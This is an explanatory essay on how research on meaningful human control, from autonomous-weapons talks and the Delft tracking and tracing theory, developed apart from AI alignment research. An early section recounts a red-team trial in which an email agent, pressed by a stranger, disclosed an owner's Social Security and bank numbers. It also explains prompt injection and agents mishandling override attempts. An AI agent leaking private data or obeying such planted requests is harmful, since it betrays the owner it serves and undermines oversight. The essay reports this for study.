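# How research on meaningful human control and research on AI alignment developed apart

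## Two research traditions on human control of AI

Meaningful human control and AI alignment are two fields of research on how people can stay in control of AI. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep the kind of control over an autonomous system that lets them be responsible for what it does. Research on it grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims or values people want them to, and it grew out of worries about very capable AI. Researchers in both fields now study programs that act on a person's behalf.

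### One leaked document, two first questions

Suppose a manager lets an AI system handle her correspondence. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, sending routine replies and arranging meetings. Someone outside the company asks for background on a project, and the system attaches a confidential document to its reply.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secretary agent" working for the head of a research group, who writes to students, collaborators and journalists and owes them different degrees of confidentiality. She could approve every message before it goes out, but then she would gain little by delegating. If she only looks over the week's mail on Friday, she will be too late to stop a document that should not have been sent.

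Leaks of this kind have happened in tests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers try to break the agents over two weeks. In one trial, they planted private details, including a Social Security number and a bank account number, in the mailbox of an invented owner. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher who was not the owner cited an urgent deadline, asked for a list of recent emails and then asked for their text, the agent returned both numbers unredacted. This staged trial shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

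A researcher on meaningful human control would first ask who understood the system well enough to answer for the leak. The manager chose the system and switched it on, but she may not have known that a polite request from a stranger could lead it to attach a file. Perhaps the IT department knew, or the company that built the system. If nobody involved both understood the system and recognised their own responsibility for its effects, then meaningful human control was missing before the message was sent, even if many people could have switched the system off.

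An alignment researcher would first ask whether the system was trying to do what its principal wanted. (The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, and "trying" is shorthand for the aim that best explains the system's behaviour.) The failure could have several causes, each needing a different fix. The system may have been serving the manager but failed to recognise that the document was confidential. It may have given the stranger's request the same weight as the manager's instructions. Or its developers may have rewarded it in training for completing requests, when they wanted something closer to discretion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, lists that last possibility as goal misspecification, where the stated objective is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

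Knowing whether an agent is aligned does not settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. If the agent served the manager faithfully but misread one label, an alignment researcher might attribute the leak to a lack of competence, and it would still be unclear who should answer for it. If the vendor's own tests had shown that the agent obeys whoever wrote to it last, and the vendor sold it anyway, the system would be badly aligned, but it would be easy to find somebody to blame.

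### Autonomous systems, language models and AI agents

An autonomous system is a machine or program that achieves goals and performs tasks without much human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the article that gave meaningful human control its philosophical theory, uses the term in roughly this sense, which covers both armed drones and self-driving cars. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) contrasts a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself towards its target, with a future weapon that would pick its own targets, learn from experience and so become hard to predict.

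A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network based on examples, rather than writing its rules by hand, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them. The model itself only turns an input into an output, so developers add other components, such as a chat window, to make a usable system.

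An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, chat, stored files and a command line. Text files held each agent's instructions and memory. OpenClaw fed these files to the model at every turn, and the agent could rewrite them. By default, a timer also prompted the agent every half hour to check whether anything needed attention. But the timers often failed, and most of the agents' actions began with a message from a person, so the agents were far from fully independent.

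This construction helps explain how a stranger can steer somebody else's agent. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an incoming email as one stream of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which words carry authority. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection, the planting of commands in material that an agent reads, as a structural feature of these systems and not a bug that engineers can simply fix. A less conspicuous method is what *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) calls a "strategic information request", a message that looks like a legitimate email task but presses the agent to disclose private details. The agent, or some check placed around it, must then establish whether the particular recipient may have a document,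 as well as whether the document is sensitive.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, arguing that the usual way of assigning blame fails for machines that learn.

Responsibility for what a machine does is usually assigned according to who controls it. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual can predict its behaviour and takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. People bear less responsibility when they have less control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking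 twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society treats the fall as an accident and bears the loss.

Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to judge the ground ahead. When it falls into a hole again, the operator has given no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered only after landing. Matthias makes the same argument about a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but that doesn't guarantee anything about a single ride. A system that learns by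 trial and error has to make errors, so the designer must permit them in advance.

Matthias thought a human expert could not check each decision, because people build many such machines for places where no expert is available or for processes too fast for one to follow. His example was a program for diagnosing lung cancer in areas without an experienced pathologist. Twenty-two years later, Baum and colleagues made a similar point about the secretary agent.

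The argument's reach depends on what someone is supposed to answer for. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. The gap therefore concerns the particular outcome, and someone may still be at fault for deciding to put the machine into use. The manager could not have foreseen this email, but she might well have known that agents sometimes leak information. Unlike Matthias's vehicle, today's language models usually have fixed weights once they are in use. But as with the vehicle, nobody can read a neural network's knowledge from its weights the way a programmer reads code, and an agent that rewrites its own instruction files changes its behaviour during use.

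Sparrow applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, without any targeting error or confusion in its orders. Sparrow asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they could predict or control what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of children who have left home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for the machine's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but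 cannot bear responsibility themselves.

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow concluded instead that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because he held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. His argument applies only as weapons become more autonomous, and he accepted that those of 2007 were still comparable to artillery.

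In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's demand and try to meet it by agreement. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for the machine's actions in advance. This identifies a person to hold responsible, but the proposal works only if consent alone can make someone responsible for events they don't control.

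### Causing an outcome and controlling it

The manager helped cause the leak, since it would not have happened had she left the agent switched off. But helping to cause a leak is a weaker relation to it than the control that would make her responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present is not enough for such control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. Acting intentionally is not always enough either, because a person may be unable to respond appropriately under the circumstances or may be in no position to appreciate what the system can really do.

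The law makes a similar distinction. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, so a court might order the manager's company to pay for the leak. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Compensation can therefore be available even when nobody had the control that would justify blame, so a rule about who pays does not close the gap Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if lawmakers hold people responsible without regard to the control they had, the result may be unfair and courts may find it hard to enforce. This warning also bears on the blank cheque. A volunteer has less reason than a scapegoat to complain of unfairness, but signing gives her no more influence over the machine.

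One theory of meaningful human control sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts. The second, tracing, requires that its behaviour can be traced to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility. Alignment researchers developed different terms, calling a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operators want and corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown.

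### Who works on each side

Philosophers of technology, lawyers, designers, roboticists and arms-control campaigners work on meaningful human control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British organisation Article 36 with bringing the term to prominence from 2013. Their handbook extends the term from weapons to vehicles, decision-support systems and medical and care robots. Much of this work appears in philosophy, law and robotics journals and in edited volumes.

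The other tradition, AI alignment, is made up of machine-learning researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers AI safety as a whole, including alignment, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of the UK's AI Security Institute and its Korean and Japanese counterparts, and of many universities. Alignment researchers publish mostly at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, in preprints and in company reports.

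The two fields sometimes share vocabulary. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work on corrigibility and, in the same passage, observe that their agents mishandled attempts to override them in ways that undermine "meaningful human control". But using the same phrase does not necessarily mean sharing a theory. Research on meaningful human control has focused on the concept of control, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that work on AI loss of control often describes the loss in close connection with misalignment and often leaves control itself undefined. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

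Several kinds of evidence help show how separate the two literatures are, why they became so, and what attempts to join them have achieved. Founding texts show how each field understood its problem. Reference lists show whom authors cited, which may differ from whom they read. Large studies of publications cover far more people but often define the fields differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, examines a network of 4,564 authors in AI safety and AI ethics, and counts joint papers because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Neither of those communities matches the fields discussed here, so the paper's figures are only indirect evidence about them.

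Deciding whether the separation is a fault takes philosophical argument rather than counting, since fields with different questions may have good reason to work apart. The most direct test comes from bridging works, which apply concepts from both literatures to one problem, especially those about language models and agents. Baum and colleagues, for example, use meaningful human control to ask which human reasons the secretary agent should follow. They have the principal write these reasons down as rules, values and conditions for referring a decision back to her, and they rely on alignment and containment mechanisms to make the agent keep to them.

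## From weapons talks to the Delft theory of meaningful human control

### A phrase that states could agree on

The British group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" prominent. In papers it began circulating in 2013, it urged governments to require such control over each individual attack. The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members first debated the subject in 2014.

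Abbink and colleagues trace the proposal to two premises. The first is that letting a machine use force without human control is ethically and legally problematic. The second is that some forms of human control are too weak to solve this problem. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes illustrated the second premise in a 2016 briefing paper for the talks, *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons*. In their example, an operator presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, but "without cognitive clarity or awareness". She presses it on purpose, and the weapon does not fire until she does, but she has no influence on the choice of target because she would have pressed the button whatever the computer had picked.

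Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer* (2015). They asked that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also asked for proper testing of the weapon and training of its operators. Testing and training happen long before an attack, so on this account control already involved more people than the operator.

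Many governments quickly accepted the phrase "meaningful human control", more readily than they did the campaign for a ban. Abbink and colleagues give three reasons. A requirement of control leaves room for weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as people can control them. Diplomats, lawyers and the public can all understand the word "control" without technical training. And states could adopt the phrase while putting off the old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. A 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, also preferred "control" to the "more passive" word "judgment", a choice diplomats were still arguing over in 2026.

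Agreement on meaningful human control came easily, partly because nobody had to define the term. Denmark could declare that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control without taking a position on any particular weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw this vagueness as a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because without a detailed account of the concept, legislators could not derive rules from it and engineers could not derive design requirements. Some scholars thought meaningful human control required a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happened, while others thought careful planning beforehand was enough. A weapon that picks its own targets after launch would be illegal under the first reading and might be legal under the second.

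### The Geneva talks in 2026

The talks have since produced an agreed text but no treaty. In 2023 the members of the convention asked a Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). This meant drafting the contents of a set of rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegations revised it for more than two years.

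The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It does not contain the words "meaningful human control". Among the measures it lists, a human should assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects. They could do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and there should be a way to deactivate it in time or have it disable itself. According to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, the chair had moved the control requirement from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on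 duties specific to autonomous weapons.

That move touched on the main political disagreement, which is whether new binding rules are needed. In March 2026, ThePrint carried a Reuters report that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed such rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Such states can accept a control requirement that restates the law, but are much less willing to accept one that adds to it.

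At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". An automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026) records why delegations cared about the word order. Israel's delegate said that treating human judgment and control as one concept encouraged readers to think of continuous human control while the weapon operates, whereas people might exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate supported the change because human control mechanisms are only some of the controls that legal compliance may need. Greece and Panama preferred the old wording but accepted the new. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns so that "control" could not come to mean control by a machine.

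Singapore's delegate objected to a proposed phrase requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. The delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position, holding that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It also insisted that the listed measures were a mandatory minimum for states.

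The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair's summary, recorded in the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. The agreement was weaker than this summary suggests. Just before the adoption, Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it did not read the references to control and human judgment as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar complaint but judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating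 a treaty. By then, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's work.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also makes it hard to say what a person must control. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, analytical programs and launchers, one component may detect a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and that these roles may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon.

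The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used the older phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome as a minimal consensus among the treaty's 128 parties. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and that the conference left it to them to recommend whether the text should have legal force.

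### Guidance control

Eight years earlier, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had published their answer to the same central question, whether someone can control a weapon without supervising it while it operates. They looked for it in the work of philosophers of free will, who had long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions.

They first chose a family of theories of responsibility, compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible even if their actions have causes like any other event. Some other philosophers believe that responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the ordinary chain of causes. On that view, handing any decision to a machine might look like giving up responsibility, since no machine has that power. Sceptics about free will think that nobody is ever responsible, which leaves nothing for a theory of control to preserve.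 Older compatibilists, such as Hobbes and Hume, thought it enough that an action came from the person's own desires and not from outside force. But a person with a seriously disordered mind also acts on their own desires, so present-day compatibilists look for a capacity for rational control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took up one influential theory of this kind, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that produces her decision be moderately responsive to reasons and that it be her own.

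A process responds to reasons if, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act or to refrain, and to follow it. For example, an agoraphobic might see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He reasons soundly that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors because the process that governs his behaviour does not respond to his reasoning. Drug addiction, brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people in the same way. The test covers circumstances that never arise, but it applies to the process actually at work and does not require that the person could have brought those circumstances about.

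The second condition excludes people whose decisions respond well to reasons that somebody else has planted, as in brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. To make a process her own, a person must take responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects, and her evidence must support both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense. She can't blame the coin for the result, because she knows that it is random and that she chose to rely on it.

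### From a single mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concerned processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the conditions to a drone by drawing on the idea, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers among others, that human thinking extends into the tools people use. If a commander decides partly by means of an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the process through which she acts. One can then ask whether the whole arrangement of operators, software and interfaces responds to reasons.

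On this view, a commander with excellent judgement may lack control if the machine's effects do not reflect her judgement. The machine need not be a moral agent or understand anything, as long as the arrangement of people and equipment behaves as the relevant reasons require. The rest of the theory builds on this analogy without arguing for it separately, so it offers little to persuade a critic who denies that a weapon can be part of somebody's decision-making.

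To make responsiveness more precise, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a justified belief can be true only by luck. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. Federer is serving for the match when you go to make coffee. While you are away, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer win match point and turn off the television. Later the rain stops and Federer does win. Your belief that he is this year's champion is justified and true, but it is not knowledge.

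Nozick explained such cases with four conditions for a person S to know a proposition P:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The television viewer's belief fails the third condition. If Federer had lost after the rain, she would still have believed he won, because her belief depended on last year's match. A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks" the truth, as a thermometer's reading follows the temperature of a room.

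These conditions are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would happen if things were different. The ordinary "if ... then" of formal logic cannot express them, because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. When no children are near a target, "if children are present, the weapon does not fire" is true of any weapon, including one that cannot detect children.

### Tracking

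In the theory's targeting example, a military agent uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. In Nozick's sense, the system tracks this fact if it would report children if they were present and would not report them if they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a second relation, between what the system does and what its users have moral reason to do. If there were no children at the target but young men carrying explosives, whom the law might allow the military to attack, the reasons would be different and the system should change its behaviour to match.

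The two relations can fail separately. A weapon might detect every child and attack anyway, following the facts but not the reasons. Another might hold its fire whenever it identified a child but be unable to tell a child from a crouching adult. Its designers would have built in the right reason, but the weapon would fail to act on it whenever it mistook a child for an adult. Tracking requires both relations. In the theory's wording, a decision-making system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery separate a person from the final effects.

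A system can produce good results without meeting this condition, as an example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues' work on explaining classifiers shows. A program learns to tell huskies from wolves using labelled photographs in which most of the wolves stand in snow and the huskies do not. It learns only to look for snow, but it classifies new photographs without a mistake as long as they follow the same pattern.

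A program that tracked the difference between wolves and huskies would identify wolves correctly, would not mistake huskies for wolves in a wide variety of settings, and would still recognise wolves when the setting changed. The snow detector identifies wolves correctly in the photographs it has seen, but it mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf and would miss a wolf on grass. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never reveal these errors. Similarly, if a weapon has performed well in exercises where all the enemy vehicles were of one type, more exercises of that kind would not show how it performs when the vehicles differ.

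Tracking can be imperfect, so systems that work with probabilities can qualify, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. The definition refers only to human reasons, so the system need not follow its operator, and the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers may count as well. A self-driving car, for example, should obey society's traffic rules rather than one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

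The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and whose they are, before anyone can establish whether a system tracks them. Two people who agree on every fact about a weapon's behaviour may therefore disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because they disagree about the ethics of using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They also accept that a controlled system may serve bad ends, and count even a deliberate unlawful attack as controlled.

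### Tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's second condition, that the process must be the person's own, became the tracing condition. Philosophers already used "tracing" to describe how blame can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

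The usual examples involve one person acting at two different times, but autonomous systems may involve many people, with machines between them. Van den Hoven had earlier studied pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, though she can override it. Her main duty is therefore to check beforehand, or have somebody check for her, whether the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips this check and then cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible for it. But she also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and she could not have known, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers have a corresponding duty to build systems that users can check.

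The resulting condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

A responsibility gap can therefore open even when everybody means well. Suppose the programmers know exactly what a weapon's limits are but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. The necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility both exist, but no single person has both. Adding supervisors would not help unless one of them had both.

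Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted tracing to ensure that someone in the chain was able and motivated to prevent an accident, not merely to identify someone to blame afterward.

### Why no operator need approve each attack

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had argued that a human must make a "near-time decision" to begin every attack. Mark Roorda disagreed, arguing that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will deploy an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that commanders who deploy it elsewhere are clearly at fault.

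The Delft theory supports Roorda on the principle. Tracking concerns how the whole arrangement would respond to different facts and reasons, and tracing concerns what at least one person understands. An arrangement can satisfy both conditions without anyone approving a particular action, and approval guarantees neither, as the example of the operator at the fire button shows. Approval can still help in practice. If a machine cannot recognise a surrender but a human observer can, including the observer makes the arrangement more responsive. But the improvement comes from her ability to notice the surrender and stop the attack, which requires time and information.

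This view makes Singapore's air-defence example easier to handle. Nobody can judge each missile in the seconds before it strikes, but commanders may know how the system tells missiles from airliners, where it fails to do so, and when to switch it off. If the system does respond to the differences between missiles and airliners, and a commander accepts responsibility for its use, it can remain under human control during an attack.

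Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless rejected Roorda's conclusion that existing procedures were enough. They drew on the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who had listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Ordering a general to assess all this does not ensure that she can. People who depend heavily on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the results. The two philosophers sided with the critics about the weapons of 2018. They held that a robot that could not tell civilians who appeared to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians was not under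 meaningful human control if it started attacks unsupervised on a disorderly battlefield.

Engineers and planners can also make the machine's task easier. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under control if it drives in a lane without them. The Geneva draft's limits on area, duration and targets do much the same for weapons, because a system with a narrower task meets fewer situations that require judgement it lacks.

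Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argued that the debate over meaningful human control had concentrated on definitions and neglected how armed forces work, especially the targeting process, in which many people share control over the use of force. A theory focused on one operator and one weapon would misdescribe even ordinary air strikes. The Delft account largely avoids this objection, because tracing can lead to anyone in the chain and because the account treats institutions as part of the system. But the 2018 article contains no study of an actual operation, and its examples do not establish how often a real targeting process includes someone who meets both of tracing's requirements. Finding out would take the kind of research into military practice that Ekelhof wanted.

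### Whose reasons, and which kind

The 2018 theory left designers to find out whose reasons a system should track. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this question in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), using the example of dual-mode vehicles, which can switch between human and automated driving.

Traffic psychologists had long described driving at three levels. A driver chooses a destination and a route at the strategic level, decides on manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. This scheme helps engineers divide the work between person and machine, but it does not show whether the car's behaviour responds to the right reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore turned to the philosophy of action and arranged reasons by their distance from the behaviour they explain. Proximal reasons, such as the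 intention to brake now, are close to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as the plan to be home by six, are further from it, and the most distant include the value of safety and the social norms of the road.

Proximal and distal reasons may belong to different people. Suppose a driver who is late wants her car to overtake on a bend, but the car does not, because its designers have built in a rule that protects oncoming traffic. The car has not followed her proximal intention, but it has followed a more distal reason that she probably shares, and that legislators and other road users certainly have, so saying only that she has "lost control" would be incomplete. The scale shows designers which reasons they are choosing between, but not which should prevail in which situation.

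Herman Veluwenkamp raised a different problem in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which is that the phrase "human moral reasons" in the original tracking condition could refer to either of two kinds of reason. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration someone acts on, from a normative reason, a consideration that really counts for or against the action. The two usually coincide, but they differ when people are mistaken or badly motivated. If a commander orders a strike on a hospital that she mistakes for an arms depot, her motivating reason favours the attack, but the patients inside are a normative reason against it. Veluwenkamp argued that tracking should concern normative reasons.

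On this reading, a weapon that recognised the hospital and held its fire against the commander's orders would satisfy the tracking condition. This fits the idea that control should keep an operation within moral limits, and it makes it harder to count a deliberate unlawful attack as a case of tracking. But if a system can meet the condition by following reasons that none of the people in charge recognises, it is less clear in what sense they control it. Motivating reasons tie the system more closely to the people who use it, including those who are wrong. The choice also matters for the theory's original purpose, because a person may reasonably object to answering for a machine that acted on considerations she never had.

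### From conditions to design requirements

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubted that meaningful human control was a good basis for policy. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019) calls the concept ill-defined and proposes that governments concentrate on certifying weapons before use. The objection applies fully to the diplomatic phrase but less to the Delft theory, which states two conditions that a system can fail. Certification also resembles the theory's demand that tracking be demonstrable. But a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a weapon that had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as snow in the background, might pass them. A certificate also cannot ensure that the person who later deploys the weapon understands it and feels responsible for what it does.

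Defenders of the concept still had to show engineers what to build. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties and illustrated them with automated vehicles and AI systems that help employers choose among job applicants.

The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to the moral circumstances in which a system ought to operate. For a hiring system, this might exclude applicants whose careers differ so much from the training data that its scores mean little.

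The second property is that people and AI systems have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other. This fails when a driver wrongly believes that her car will brake for a stationary lorry, or when the car's software classifies her as watching the road just because her hands are on the wheel.

The third property is that people should be held responsible only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. A recruiter may have the authority to overrule a ranking but little ability to judge it, with thirty seconds for each applicant and no access to the reasons for the score. An engineer may see a flaw but lack the authority to delay the launch. Blaming either of them for the whole outcome would be unfair in the way Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had warned about.

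The fourth is an explicit link between the actions of the AI system and those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. This comes closest to the original tracing condition. The other three describe what has to be in place around it, and a development team can discuss each of them before the system exists. But they are not measurements, so a team would still have to decide for itself how compatible two representations must be, or how much time a recruiter needs to be able to disagree.

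By 2024 the concept had spread widely enough to have its own research handbook, with parts on philosophy, law, engineering and perspectives that cut across them. Its editors, Abbink and colleagues, include both Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but they state that they do not aim to defend or settle on a single notion of meaningful human control. The first chapter of the philosophical part expands a leading theory, another chapter examines what states must do under international criminal law to ensure control in autonomous warfare, and another offers a framework for designing vehicles together with the traffic systems around them.

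The editors' introduction also gives the concept a second purpose. The editors want individuals to stay in control of, and responsible for, what complex systems do, and they also want societies to keep some control over the direction of technology. Tracking and tracing fit the first purpose better, since tracing ends with a particular person. The tracing condition requires someone such as a commander or an engineer to "understand the capabilities of the system", and it is less obvious how a whole society could do that. The editors also caution against overrating human control. Self-driving cars avoid the risk of drunk driving, and in some settings people may be safer if they give a machine more independence.

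## From fears about advanced AI to intent alignment and corrigibility

### What a machine can do and what it would do

The alignment literature began with work on machines that did not yet exist. In 2006, Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* as a chapter for a book about global catastrophes, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. The chapter concerns machines far more intelligent than people, and Yudkowsky reported that he found no major earlier works on their risks to cite.

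Much of the chapter distinguishes what such a machine could do from what it would do. A superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but we would need a reason to think it would aim to do so before expecting a future full of them. Yudkowsky found that the predictions that AI will wipe out humanity and that it will save millions of lives both lacked such a reason. He wanted researchers to stop forecasting what "AIs" in general will do and learn how to build a particular system whose aims they could vouch for. He called this work Friendly AI.

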